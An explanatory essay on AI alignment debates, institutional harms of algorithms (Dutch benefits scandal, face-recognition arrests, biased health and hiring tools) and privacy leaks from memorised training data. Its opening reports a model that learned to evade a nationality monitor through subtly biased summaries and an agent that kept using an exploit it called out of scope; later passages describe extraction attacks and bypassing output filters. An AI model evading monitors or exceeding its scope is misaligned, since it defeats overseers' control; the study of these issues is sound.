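These verdicts depend on knowing what a model is trying to do, and Christiano admitted in 2018 that it was unclear how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the problem with an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which then made the decision. They rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities,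 while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, a bias the monitor did not detect.

The model might have been planning to conceal the bias, or it might have learned a reflex of writing more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question. The applicants are refused either way, but the distinction matters to a developer who wants to know whether the model would look for ways around the next monitor too.

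One reply is that researchers can test for intent by changing the situation. Smith and colleagues compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to change what the owner believes. A researcher could tell the loan model that nobody was monitoring its summaries and see whether it began to mention nationality. The results can be ambiguous, because a new prompt may change a model's beliefs or lead it to play a role.

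Researchers can also look inside the model for evidence of its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal. They found that the model's internal activity contained a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and that its moves were broadly consistent with this map. But the researchers had set the goal and knew what to look for. They note that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

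*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that six models all represented what a user was trying to accomplish with a message, but three of them didn't act on it by default. For example, when a person shared their first finished creative project, these models would suggest improvements, which missed the point of the message. According to the paper, this may reflect a habit of offering feedback as much as a lack of ability. Inspecting a model can therefore sometimes rule out ignorance as the cause of a failure without showing that the model wasn't trying.

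A model's written reasoning sometimes gives more direct evidence of what it is trying to do. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Since the agent had noted that the exploit was out of scope, it is hard to call its behaviour a misunderstanding. Smith and colleagues think such reasoning is a sound guide to deception in current models but may not remain a complete one.

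The other half of the definition, what the operator wants, is no easier to observe. Großmann points out that if nobody fixes the intention in advance, people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended afterwards. He recommends judging a system by what was knowable at the time, as courts judge a person in negligence cases. A developer that had written down a rule against giving out private phone numbers could at least show that a leak went against its wishes.

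If defenders of the narrow view instead adopted Dung's undemanding sense of "goal", they would have to call Amazon's hiring tool misaligned, just as defenders of the broad view do. In Dung's sense, a system has a goal if it is useful to describe it as having one, even if it has no inner motive. The tool therefore had the goal of finding more résumés like the old ones, which wasn't the goal Amazon intended.

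## The case that institutions, not models, cause the harm

People at Amazon chose the résumés that its hiring tool learned from, and the applicants had no say. Writers who hold the institutional view think that choices like this are the main cause of the harm, and that the word "misalignment" hides them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) notes that the word can be a euphemism when it describes a biased decision about someone's job, credit score or criminal record. An article in The Conversation adds that talk of alignment presents AI companies as protecting users from rogue AI, when the same companies build systems that may do harm.

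An influential version of this criticism, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), examined how developers chose training text for language models. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Another team cleaned a large web collection by deleting every page that contained any of about 400 mostly sexual words. Bender and colleagues warned that such a filter would also remove pages on which gay and transgender people write about their own lives. They recommended that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document.

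Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, extended the criticism to safety research. They argued for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies software together with the people and organisations around it. They said that technologists should not decide alone "what risks count, what harms matter". They also pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

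The article in The Conversation accepts that alignment research may be useful, and Bristow and colleagues find that its supporters and critics back many of the same policies. The two sides disagree mainly about where to look for causes and who should choose the remedies.

Another response is to include the missing people in the measurement. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment in a group of people and AI systems as the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. If 100 members split evenly between two incompatible goals, the score is 0.51. If ten members oppose the other ninety, it is 0.18. The full formula also weights each conflict by how much both sides care about the issue. If the ten care as much as possible (a weight of 1) and the ninety care little (0.1), the score falls to about 0.06. A policy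 that ruined a small minority while most people paid little attention would therefore produce a very low misalignment score.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims later. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model used citizenship as a risk factor and gave higher scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave them no explanation of the scores.

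If an official found a fault, even a missing signature, the tax administration could demand the whole year's allowance back. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused payment plans to parents they accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence. Early official estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

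The repayment rule made the harm severe, and the model helped determine who suffered it. Without the model, the rule would still have ruined whichever families officials chose to check, and officials opened some of the harshest investigations because they suspected a particular childcare agency, not because of a score. With the model but without the rule, foreigners would still have faced extra checks, which is discrimination, but most families could have corrected a mistake without losing a year's benefits.

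### Wrongful arrests after face searches

Police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least 16 people after false face-recognition matches. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of them, knew of 15 by June 2026. ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* lists ten states where this happened. The list doesn't include Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque in 2024. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. Like the incident databases' totals, these counts miss unreported cases and can't give an error rate.

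One of the 15, Robert Dillon, lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance pictures through a face search, which returned Dillon with a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A restaurant worker then picked Dillon's photo from a lineup, and police obtained a warrant. According to the ACLU of Florida, police didn't tell the court that a worker had called the suspect a regular customer, or that license-plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's car nearby.

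The lineup added less evidence than it seemed to. A face search returns the most similar faces in a database, so a wrong result is often someone who resembles the suspect. When police put that person's photo among photos of random strangers, a witness is likely to choose the lookalike. Yu and Wessler, in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, attribute at least seven of the arrests to lineups of this kind.

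Yu and Wessler also describe cases in which police overlooked obvious evidence. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police wanted. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search. The bank investigator told police in two of the three counties only that someone had "recognized" the suspect.

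The software also contributes. Most known victims of these arrests are Black, and several studies have found higher false-match rates for people of colour. A more accurate system would send police after fewer innocent people. But Biometric Update notes that the accuracy of the best algorithms now differs little between groups in US government tests, and it mainly blames police for treating a match as proof. Even a system with equal error rates across groups could return a lookalike when the real suspect isn't in the database.

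Detroit is an example of how policy can reduce police use of face search. Under a 2024 settlement, its police may no longer request a warrant based only on a face-search lead and a photo lineup. According to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, but police may also miss some correct leads. The city has three known wrongful arrests, which are too few to measure the effect on such arrests.

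### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where the model is harder to separate from the institution. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many hospitals and insurers use commercial software to help choose patients. The industry applies such software to about 200 million people a year. The researchers examined one product at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones.

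The software predicted a patient's medical costs for the following year from their insurance claims, without using their race. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile. The scores predicted costs well for both races, so an auditor who checked only whether the software did its assigned task would have found little wrong.

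At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally sick white patients, partly because they faced more barriers to getting treatment, so the software gave a sick Black patient the same score as a healthier white one. The researchers calculated that if the programme had admitted equally sick patients of both races, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

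To test whether the prediction target was responsible, the researchers trained new models on the same data. When a model predicted total costs, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, they made up 26.7%. The product's maker confirmed the original problem in data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same scores, and the new target reduced that excess illness by 84%.

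Someone who holds the broad view of alignment could call this a clear case of a badly specified objective. The software predicted cost well, but cost was a poor stand-in for need, and a better target removed most of the gap without any change to the hospitals. The institutional reading is that people chose cost because insurance records made it easy to measure and because the programmes were partly meant to save money. Patients couldn't see or contest their scores, and researchers needed unusual access to hospital records to find the gap.

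Both readings can be true of the same product, but they imply different things about other products. If designers overlooked the difference between cost and need, publishing the result should lead them to choose better targets. If buyers mainly want to save money, some makers will keep predicting cost until customers or regulators demand something else. Changing the target also doesn't fix the unequal access to care that lowered spending on sick Black patients.

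### Making institutions legally responsible

People who think institutions cause the harm usually want the law to hold them responsible. Lawsuits over wrongful arrests have had mixed results. In August 2025, a judge dismissed Woodruff's suit against a Detroit officer because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, 2025). In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's suit go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio alleges that the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads, so a written rule may achieve little if officers face no consequences for ignoring it.

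Hiring software also raises the question of who is liable when one company makes a tool and another uses it. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of employers that had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, though not that it was an employment agency.

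A ruling on 22 June 2026 made it harder for Workday, which makes the screening tools, to shift responsibility to the employers that use them. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday can be directly liable under California's fair-employment law for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Applicants who live outside California can also sue under that law, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin also allowed a claim that the tools screened out people based on indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

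Many of the claims rely on a doctrine called disparate impact, which *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out in steps. Applicants must first identify a seemingly neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs without that effect. None of these steps depends on the software's objective, so a court can decide these cases without settling the dispute over what counts as alignment.

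More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, so applicants still don't know whether the software treated them unfairly. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed. In July 2026, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

New York City has tried to expose bias without waiting for a lawsuit. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though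 it might then face a claim under other laws.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that carry a lot of weight in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. But the New York State Comptroller found weak enforcement in a December 2025 audit. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, possibly because applicants don't know that software has scored them.

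European privacy regulators can act against a developer before anyone proves an individual loss. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month. It restored the service after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

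In the same month as the Italian fine, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on models trained on personal data. According to the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it is insignificant. Developers may train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and don't override people's rights. A business that deploys another company's model should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. Regulators can order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or the model itself. The opinion leaves most of these questions for regulators to settle case by case.

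The EU's AI Act goes further by setting duties that apply before a system reaches the people it might harm. Its "high-risk" uses include screening job applicants and assessing claims for public benefits, so it would probably cover a system like the Dutch tax administration's. Providers must examine their training data for bias and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Privacy and equality laws apply in the meantime, but people often can't use them until they discover that a system has wronged them.

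### When many institutions share one model

An important objection to the institutional view is that a widely used model affects more decisions than any one institution controls. Employers have rejected 1.1 billion applications through Workday's platform, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. Correcting a shared screening model could change the scores of applicants to thousands of companies, while an employer that changes its own hiring policy helps only the people who apply there.

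A fault in a shared model can also affect decisions at many institutions. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, but that may not help if the next employer uses the same software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with common components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably increased this tendency, but the results for systems built on the same pretrained model were mixed.

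Defenders of the institutional view can reply that the maker of a shared model is an institution too. Somebody at the company chooses the training data, decides what to test and approves each update. The case for holding the developer liable gets stronger as more decisions depend on its model. The June 2026 ruling would allow such liability in Workday's case. The health-care software also supports this reply, since its maker chose the target that gave Black patients lower scores.

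But the reply makes the institutional view harder to test. Every model has a maker, so if each of the maker's technical choices counts as an institutional cause, no fault in a model could count against the view. The view is more informative if its defenders ask, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, which change would have prevented the harm. A better model would have done little for Dutch families who faced ruinous repayment demands, and Detroit's police could reduce the risk of wrongful arrest by changing their own rules. In the health-care case, however, changing the model's target removed most of the measured gap without any change to the hospitals.

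General-purpose language models divide control further. An employer that rents one to score résumés usually can't inspect the model's training data, and the developer can't foresee every use. If the scores vary with the names on the résumés, the employer can hide the names or stop using the model, but only the developer can correct the fault for every customer.

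## Whether models give out personal data they were trained on

Once a language model has memorised someone's phone number in training, removing it requires changing the model. Researchers have shown that some models can reproduce contact details from their training text, but it is much less clear how often this happens when users aren't trying to extract them. Models can also expose personal facts by inferring them from what someone writes, or by passing on chats and files, but neither requires memorisation.

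### Why models memorise

Suppose a web page used in pretraining gives a plumber's name and then his phone number. Knowledge of English doesn't help with the digits, so a model can predict them well only if its weights hold some trace of that page or another like it. A single page changes the weights very little, but each further copy changes them in the same direction. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text, cites a finding that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore increases memorisation about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

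Larger models memorise more of their training data, presumably because they have more capacity to store it. A longer prompt also makes memorised text easier to extract, because it narrows down which text the model is continuing.

Researchers usually measure memorisation with a prefix test. They give the model a prefix, which is the text that came just before a passage in the training data. The model then picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at each step. If it produces the passage exactly, the passage counts as extractable.

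In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that training data could be extracted from a model even without knowing what to look for. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes this work. The team generated 600,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2 and checked by hand 1,800 to which the model gave an unusually high probability. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data, and about 13% of those included names or contact details of people or companies. Given a short snippet of web text, GPT-2 also produced the work address, email address, phone number and fax number of a man the team calls Peter W, whose details were on only six web pages.

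In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT seldom output training data under the standard tests, but asking it to repeat one word forever could make it produce other text, some of it memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) recounts how researchers later extracted passages of news articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Post-training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

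### How often contact details come out under test

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (February 2026), Subramani, Ghate and Diab applied the prefix test to personal details. They searched the Pile, a public collection of training text, and checked a sample of the results by hand, leaving 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They then gave Pythia-6.9b, a research model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail. The model completed 13.6% of the details exactly.

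The rate was about 20% for email addresses, 14% for IP addresses and only 4% for phone numbers (six out of 142, judging by the paper's percentages). The smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of all the details. Shorter prefixes made the outputs less similar to the true details. Even with ten-token prefixes, the average similarity was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is an exact copy, though some of that could come from guessable parts such as "gmail.com".

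A model can also guess whole email addresses. If a page has just named Jane Smith of a company called Acme, a model that has never seen the page might still produce jane.smith@acme.com. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, therefore measured how much of each detail already appeared in the prompt. Their cue score is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the detail share, divided by the detail's length. If a page lists a ten-digit fax number and then a phone number that differs only in the last digit, the phone number scores about 0.9.

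In a test of three models in 32 languages, the largest model reproduced 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers when given the preceding 100 tokens. The email addresses it got right had an average cue score of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The success rate was almost zero in every language for details with a cue score below 0.5.

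Prompts that gave only a person's name and asked for an email address succeeded about 0.06% of the time. Roughly 80% of the addresses recovered were Gmail addresses, and they mostly followed common formats such as first name, dot, last name. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), also found it hard to get contact details from a name alone, except for details that often appeared beside the name in the training data, which may not be private.

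Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests greatly overstated the risk. Their results weaken the case that a model must have memorised any email address it gets right. But they used different models, training text and personal details from Subramani and colleagues, and found much lower rates even before controlling for cues, so they haven't shown how many of the 13.6% were guesses. Their control also excludes some real memorisation. A model may have memorised Jane Smith's address, but the test doesn't count it because the address can be guessed from her name.

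A stranger gets Jane Smith's address whether the model copies it from its training data or guesses it correctly. The difference matters more to the developer, because deleting the address from the training data would prevent the model from copying it but not from guessing it.

A more general way to separate copying from guessing is to run the same test on text the model can't have seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model reproduced 7.5% of ten-token passages from its training data and 1.8% of ten-token passages written after its training ended, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guessing. For 50-token passages, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

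Subramani and colleagues didn't include a fair comparison, which would use the details of people who don't appear in the training data. This comparison is important because contact details are usually short, which makes them easier to guess, although ten random digits are much harder to guess than ten tokens of prose.

Cooper and colleagues would also call a passage extractable only if somebody could get it out in a realistic number of attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt may still be far likelier than comparable unseen text, which is evidence that the model memorised it. But a person would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The difference between memorised and extractable text could matter under the European test of whether a model counts as anonymous.

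### What GPT-4o associates with a name

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a browser tool called LMP2 to test what a chatbot can tell others about a person. 303 residents of the European Union used it to test OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant entered their full name, chose some traits from a list of 50 and supplied the true answers. The tool put the name into several differently worded sentences and measured which completions GPT-4o was more likely to give.

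Participants judged 45% of the top guesses correct. GPT-4o was right about sex or gender 94% of the time, sexual orientation 83%, native language 78% and eye colour 74%. It did worst on height, weight and date of birth. Its guesses were right 61% of the time for facts that participants had seen or put online, and 32% for other facts.

Models could be guessing much of this from people's names, which often indicate sex and first language. Accuracy was 50% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for those who thought it didn't. Always guessing the most common answer would also often be right for some traits, but Staufer and Morehouse found that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits, such as blue eyes.

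However, some of the groups in that check were very small, and the tool's method may have helped GPT-4o. The tool gave it the first two characters of the true answer and of alternatives, and "bl" is a strong hint for an eye colour. The 45% is therefore not the share of facts GPT-4o would get right if a stranger asked about someone. Staufer and Morehouse accept that they can't fully rule out guesses based on names.

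The study is also weak evidence about the facts people most want to protect. In an earlier survey, 155 people worried most that a model might know or invent their phone number, followed by their home address and medical conditions. But fewer than 3% of LMP2's users chose to test their phone number or a medical condition. When the researchers tested models on famous people, a typical error was answering a request for a phone number with just "+1", according to PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026).

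Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a violation of their privacy, perhaps because most had picked harmless traits. Even so, 72% wanted the option to have what models generate about them erased or corrected. Wrong answers can also hurt people. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-2 once produced a news story that named a real murder victim as the killer in an unrelated case.

### What models copy when nobody is trying to make them

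A prefix test measures capability, because the researcher supplies the start of the document they want back. To measure propensity as well, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) developed a method called PROPME in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They ran three models, Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (7 billion) and OLMo 3 (32 billion), each with several kinds of prompt. They could search the full training data for matches with each output because it is public for all three models.

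The researchers prompted the models with nothing, with everyday sentences, or with the first 50 tokens of a training document. They removed any everyday sentence that appeared in the training data, so that it couldn't act as a prefix. They generated 10,000 outputs for each combination of model, training set and kind of prompt.

Their propensity score compares copying under an ordinary or empty prompt, *f_p*, with copying under the prefix test, *f_c*:

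PM = *f_p* / (*f_p* + *f_c*)

A score of 0 means that the model copied only under the prefix test, 0.5 means that it copied equally in both conditions, and anything higher means that it copied more when nobody was trying to extract anything. With no prompt, OLMo 3's outputs reproduced an average of 2.5% of a matching document, allowing for small differences, compared with 0.9% under the prefix test. Its score is therefore 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.9), or about 0.74. When the prompts were natural sentences, the models scored between 0.02 and 0.20.

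The score is only a ratio, so a model that copies constantly in both conditions gets 0.5, and so does one that hardly ever copies in either. Barmina and colleagues therefore also report how often outputs contained a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words:

| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentence on a subject close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
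| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Most of the text that models copied without a prompt was boilerplate. The researchers chose 100 matching outputs from OLMo 3, mainly for their length, and 72 were coding exercises or code. About half of Comma's were software licences and code, and DFM Decoder often reproduced formulaic notices from old newspapers. Such text is rarely private. But repetition doesn't explain all of the copying, since 6.6% of Comma's outputs with no prompt contained a long passage that occurs only once in its training data, compared with 5.1% under the prefix test.

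On the narrow view of alignment, the rates for everyday sentences matter more than the prefix test. Those rates are low, but they cover copying of every kind, not just of personal data. The models also had no post-training, which could raise or lower the rates. The 41.4% isn't a rate for ordinary use either, because people who use a chatbot never send an empty prompt to a model without post-training.

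### The argument that models are not databases

Some sceptics think regulators misunderstand what a model is. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that a model holds no records to look up. Its weights represent how likely one piece of text is to follow another. If a chatbot writes that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago, it may have combined a common name with a common profession and a big city. On this argument, the law should deal with what a model discloses, and treating the weights as stored personal data would discourage useful products to prevent a rare harm.

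ICLE adds that word-for-word copying is uncommon. It cites rates of about 1–4% in recent tests of leading models and points out that the most effective extraction methods use contrived prompts. People whose details appear widely online, such as academics and journalists, are most at risk. A model is unlikely to reveal a private person's details unless many pages repeat them.

The point about guessing is sound, and the retest by Luo and colleagues supports it. Some of the other evidence is weaker than ICLE suggests. ICLE divides the 604 copied samples from GPT-2 by the total of 600,000 samples to get a rate of 0.1%. That rate is a minimum, because the researchers checked only 1,800 samples and found copied text in a third of them. ICLE also lists phone numbers among the predictable strings that models reproduce most easily, but Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia reproduced them least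 often.

Models can also give out personal details that appear on only a few web pages. Peter W's were on six. GPT-2 also generated a fictitious conversation between two real users whose names appeared together only twice on the web, both times in leaked chat logs.

Even if models rarely copied training data into their answers, many people could be affected. If one answer in a million gave out a private detail, a billion answers would contain a thousand such details. A model can also contain personal data without storing it in separate records the way a database does. That mainly makes the data harder to find and delete, which is a problem for anyone who asks a developer to erase it.

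A related objection is that a program that picks words partly at random will sometimes reproduce real text by luck. Cooper and colleagues answer that the test is how much more likely the model is to produce that text than comparable text it never saw. Luck can't plausibly explain a long passage that is many orders of magnitude more likely.

### What reduces memorisation

Repetition increases memorisation, so removing duplicates from the training data should reduce it. *Merlin* cites a 2022 study in which removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. However, in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) of Imperial College London found that near-duplicates have much of the effect of exact copies. They trained four models further on data containing invented 100-token passages and altered copies of them. They then measured how reliably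 they could identify, with a statistical test, which passages had been in the data, and calculated how many exact copies would have given the same result.

A copy with ten of its 100 tokens replaced had 60–65% of the effect of an exact copy, so two such copies had a larger effect than one exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still had 13–19% of the effect. The models mostly retained the shared words, not the meaning, so a completely reworded copy would have little effect.

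Such near-copies are common. In one large training set from which duplicate documents had already been removed, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 that differed by about 10% and more than 20,000 that differed by up to half. Developers could remove these too, but Ntumba (2026) notes in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* that stricter filtering could also remove valuable text and make models perform worse.

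Developers can instead filter out the personal details, as Subramani and colleagues recommend. Software can find email addresses quite reliably by their format. Phone numbers are harder to find because many other numbers look like them. In the Pile, the researchers' detector flagged about 1.3 million numbers, but they estimate that only 280,000 were real phone numbers. Deleting everything it flagged would also remove about a million other numbers. They didn't measure how many real details the detector missed, and it doesn't cover home addresses or medical facts, which have no fixed format. More accurate detectors exist, but they are too slow for such large collections. A filter would also have to separate private facts from public ones, such as those in a president's biography.

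Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Training involves chance, so the same data could produce many different models. If two sets of training data are identical except that one contains an extra record, differential privacy ensures that no outcome is more than *e*^ε times as likely with one set as with the other, where the developer chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, that limit is about 1.1, so the model would be almost as likely to produce a person's number if the record containing it had been left out.

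To achieve this, developers usually limit how much each training example can change the weights and add random noise. The noise obscures useful patterns as well as private facts, so the model performs worse, and a smaller ε requires more noise. ICLE lists this loss of performance among the method's main drawbacks, as do Staufer and Morehouse.

The guarantee is also weaker for facts that appear in several records. If ε is 1, one page can change the odds of an outcome by a factor of up to 2.7, but six pages can change them by up to about 400. To protect Peter W fully, a developer would have to treat all six pages about him as one record. Wallace and colleagues saw no effective way to do this across the web, partly because a single page can contain details of many people.

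Those methods apply before or during training. If someone asks a developer to delete their data afterwards, retraining the whole model would be very expensive. Unlearning is meant to remove particular information from a finished model by adjusting its weights. Staufer and Morehouse report that it is still hard to do at scale and hard to verify, because further training or a cleverly worded prompt can bring the information back. Unlearning can also make the model worse at other things.

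Ordinary further training doesn't erase much memorized text either. DFM Decoder is a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text, with a third of the mix drawn from Comma's original data. When both models were given the same prefixes, 11.4% of DFM Decoder's outputs contained a long passage from the original data, compared with 13.6% of Comma's.

Finally, a company can check a chatbot's answers and block any that contain personal details. This doesn't require retraining, but it leaves the data in the weights, and anyone who runs an open model can switch the filter off. Users can also get around filters, for example by asking for a number with its digits spelled out. A filter also has to work out which phone numbers are private, because blocking all of them would stop the chatbot from giving out a restaurant's number.

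### Measuring leaks in ordinary use

To find out how often personal data leaks in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations with a widely used chatbot. They would pick out the personal details in its answers, exclude any that came from the user, a file or a web search, and search the model's full training data for the rest. The model could still have guessed a detail that appears there, so they would also need to ask it similar questions about people who aren't in the training data and count how often it is right.

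The sample would have to be very large. If researchers found no leaks in 10,000 answers, the true rate could be as high as about three in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million answers with no leaks. They should also record how sensitive each leaked detail is and how many pages it appears on. If nearly all the leaks were of widely published details, ICLE's view would look much stronger. Leaks of details from only one or two pages would mean that removing duplicates isn't enough.

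Usually only the developer has both the conversations and the training data. A 2025 study cited by Barmina and colleagues tested chatbots with harmless prompts, but it had to compare their answers with a snapshot of the web instead of the training data. Giving outside researchers the conversations would create a new privacy risk for the people in them. A developer could avoid this by running the search on its own systems and letting an independent auditor check the method and the counts.

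## Privacy loss through inference, agents and chat services

Memorised training data is the source of only one of the five kinds of privacy incident that Mireshghallah and Li (2025) list in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*:

- a model repeats personal data from its training text
- a chat company exposes people's conversations, or uses them in ways they didn't knowingly agree to
- an agent passes on information from a conversation, file or inbox to the wrong person
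- a model infers a fact that someone never stated, such as their age or location
- a model with web search gathers scattered public facts about one person

In their example of gathering public facts, a ChatGPT research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment inside a web page's code. Even a pet's name can be sensitive, because websites often ask for one when someone has forgotten a password.

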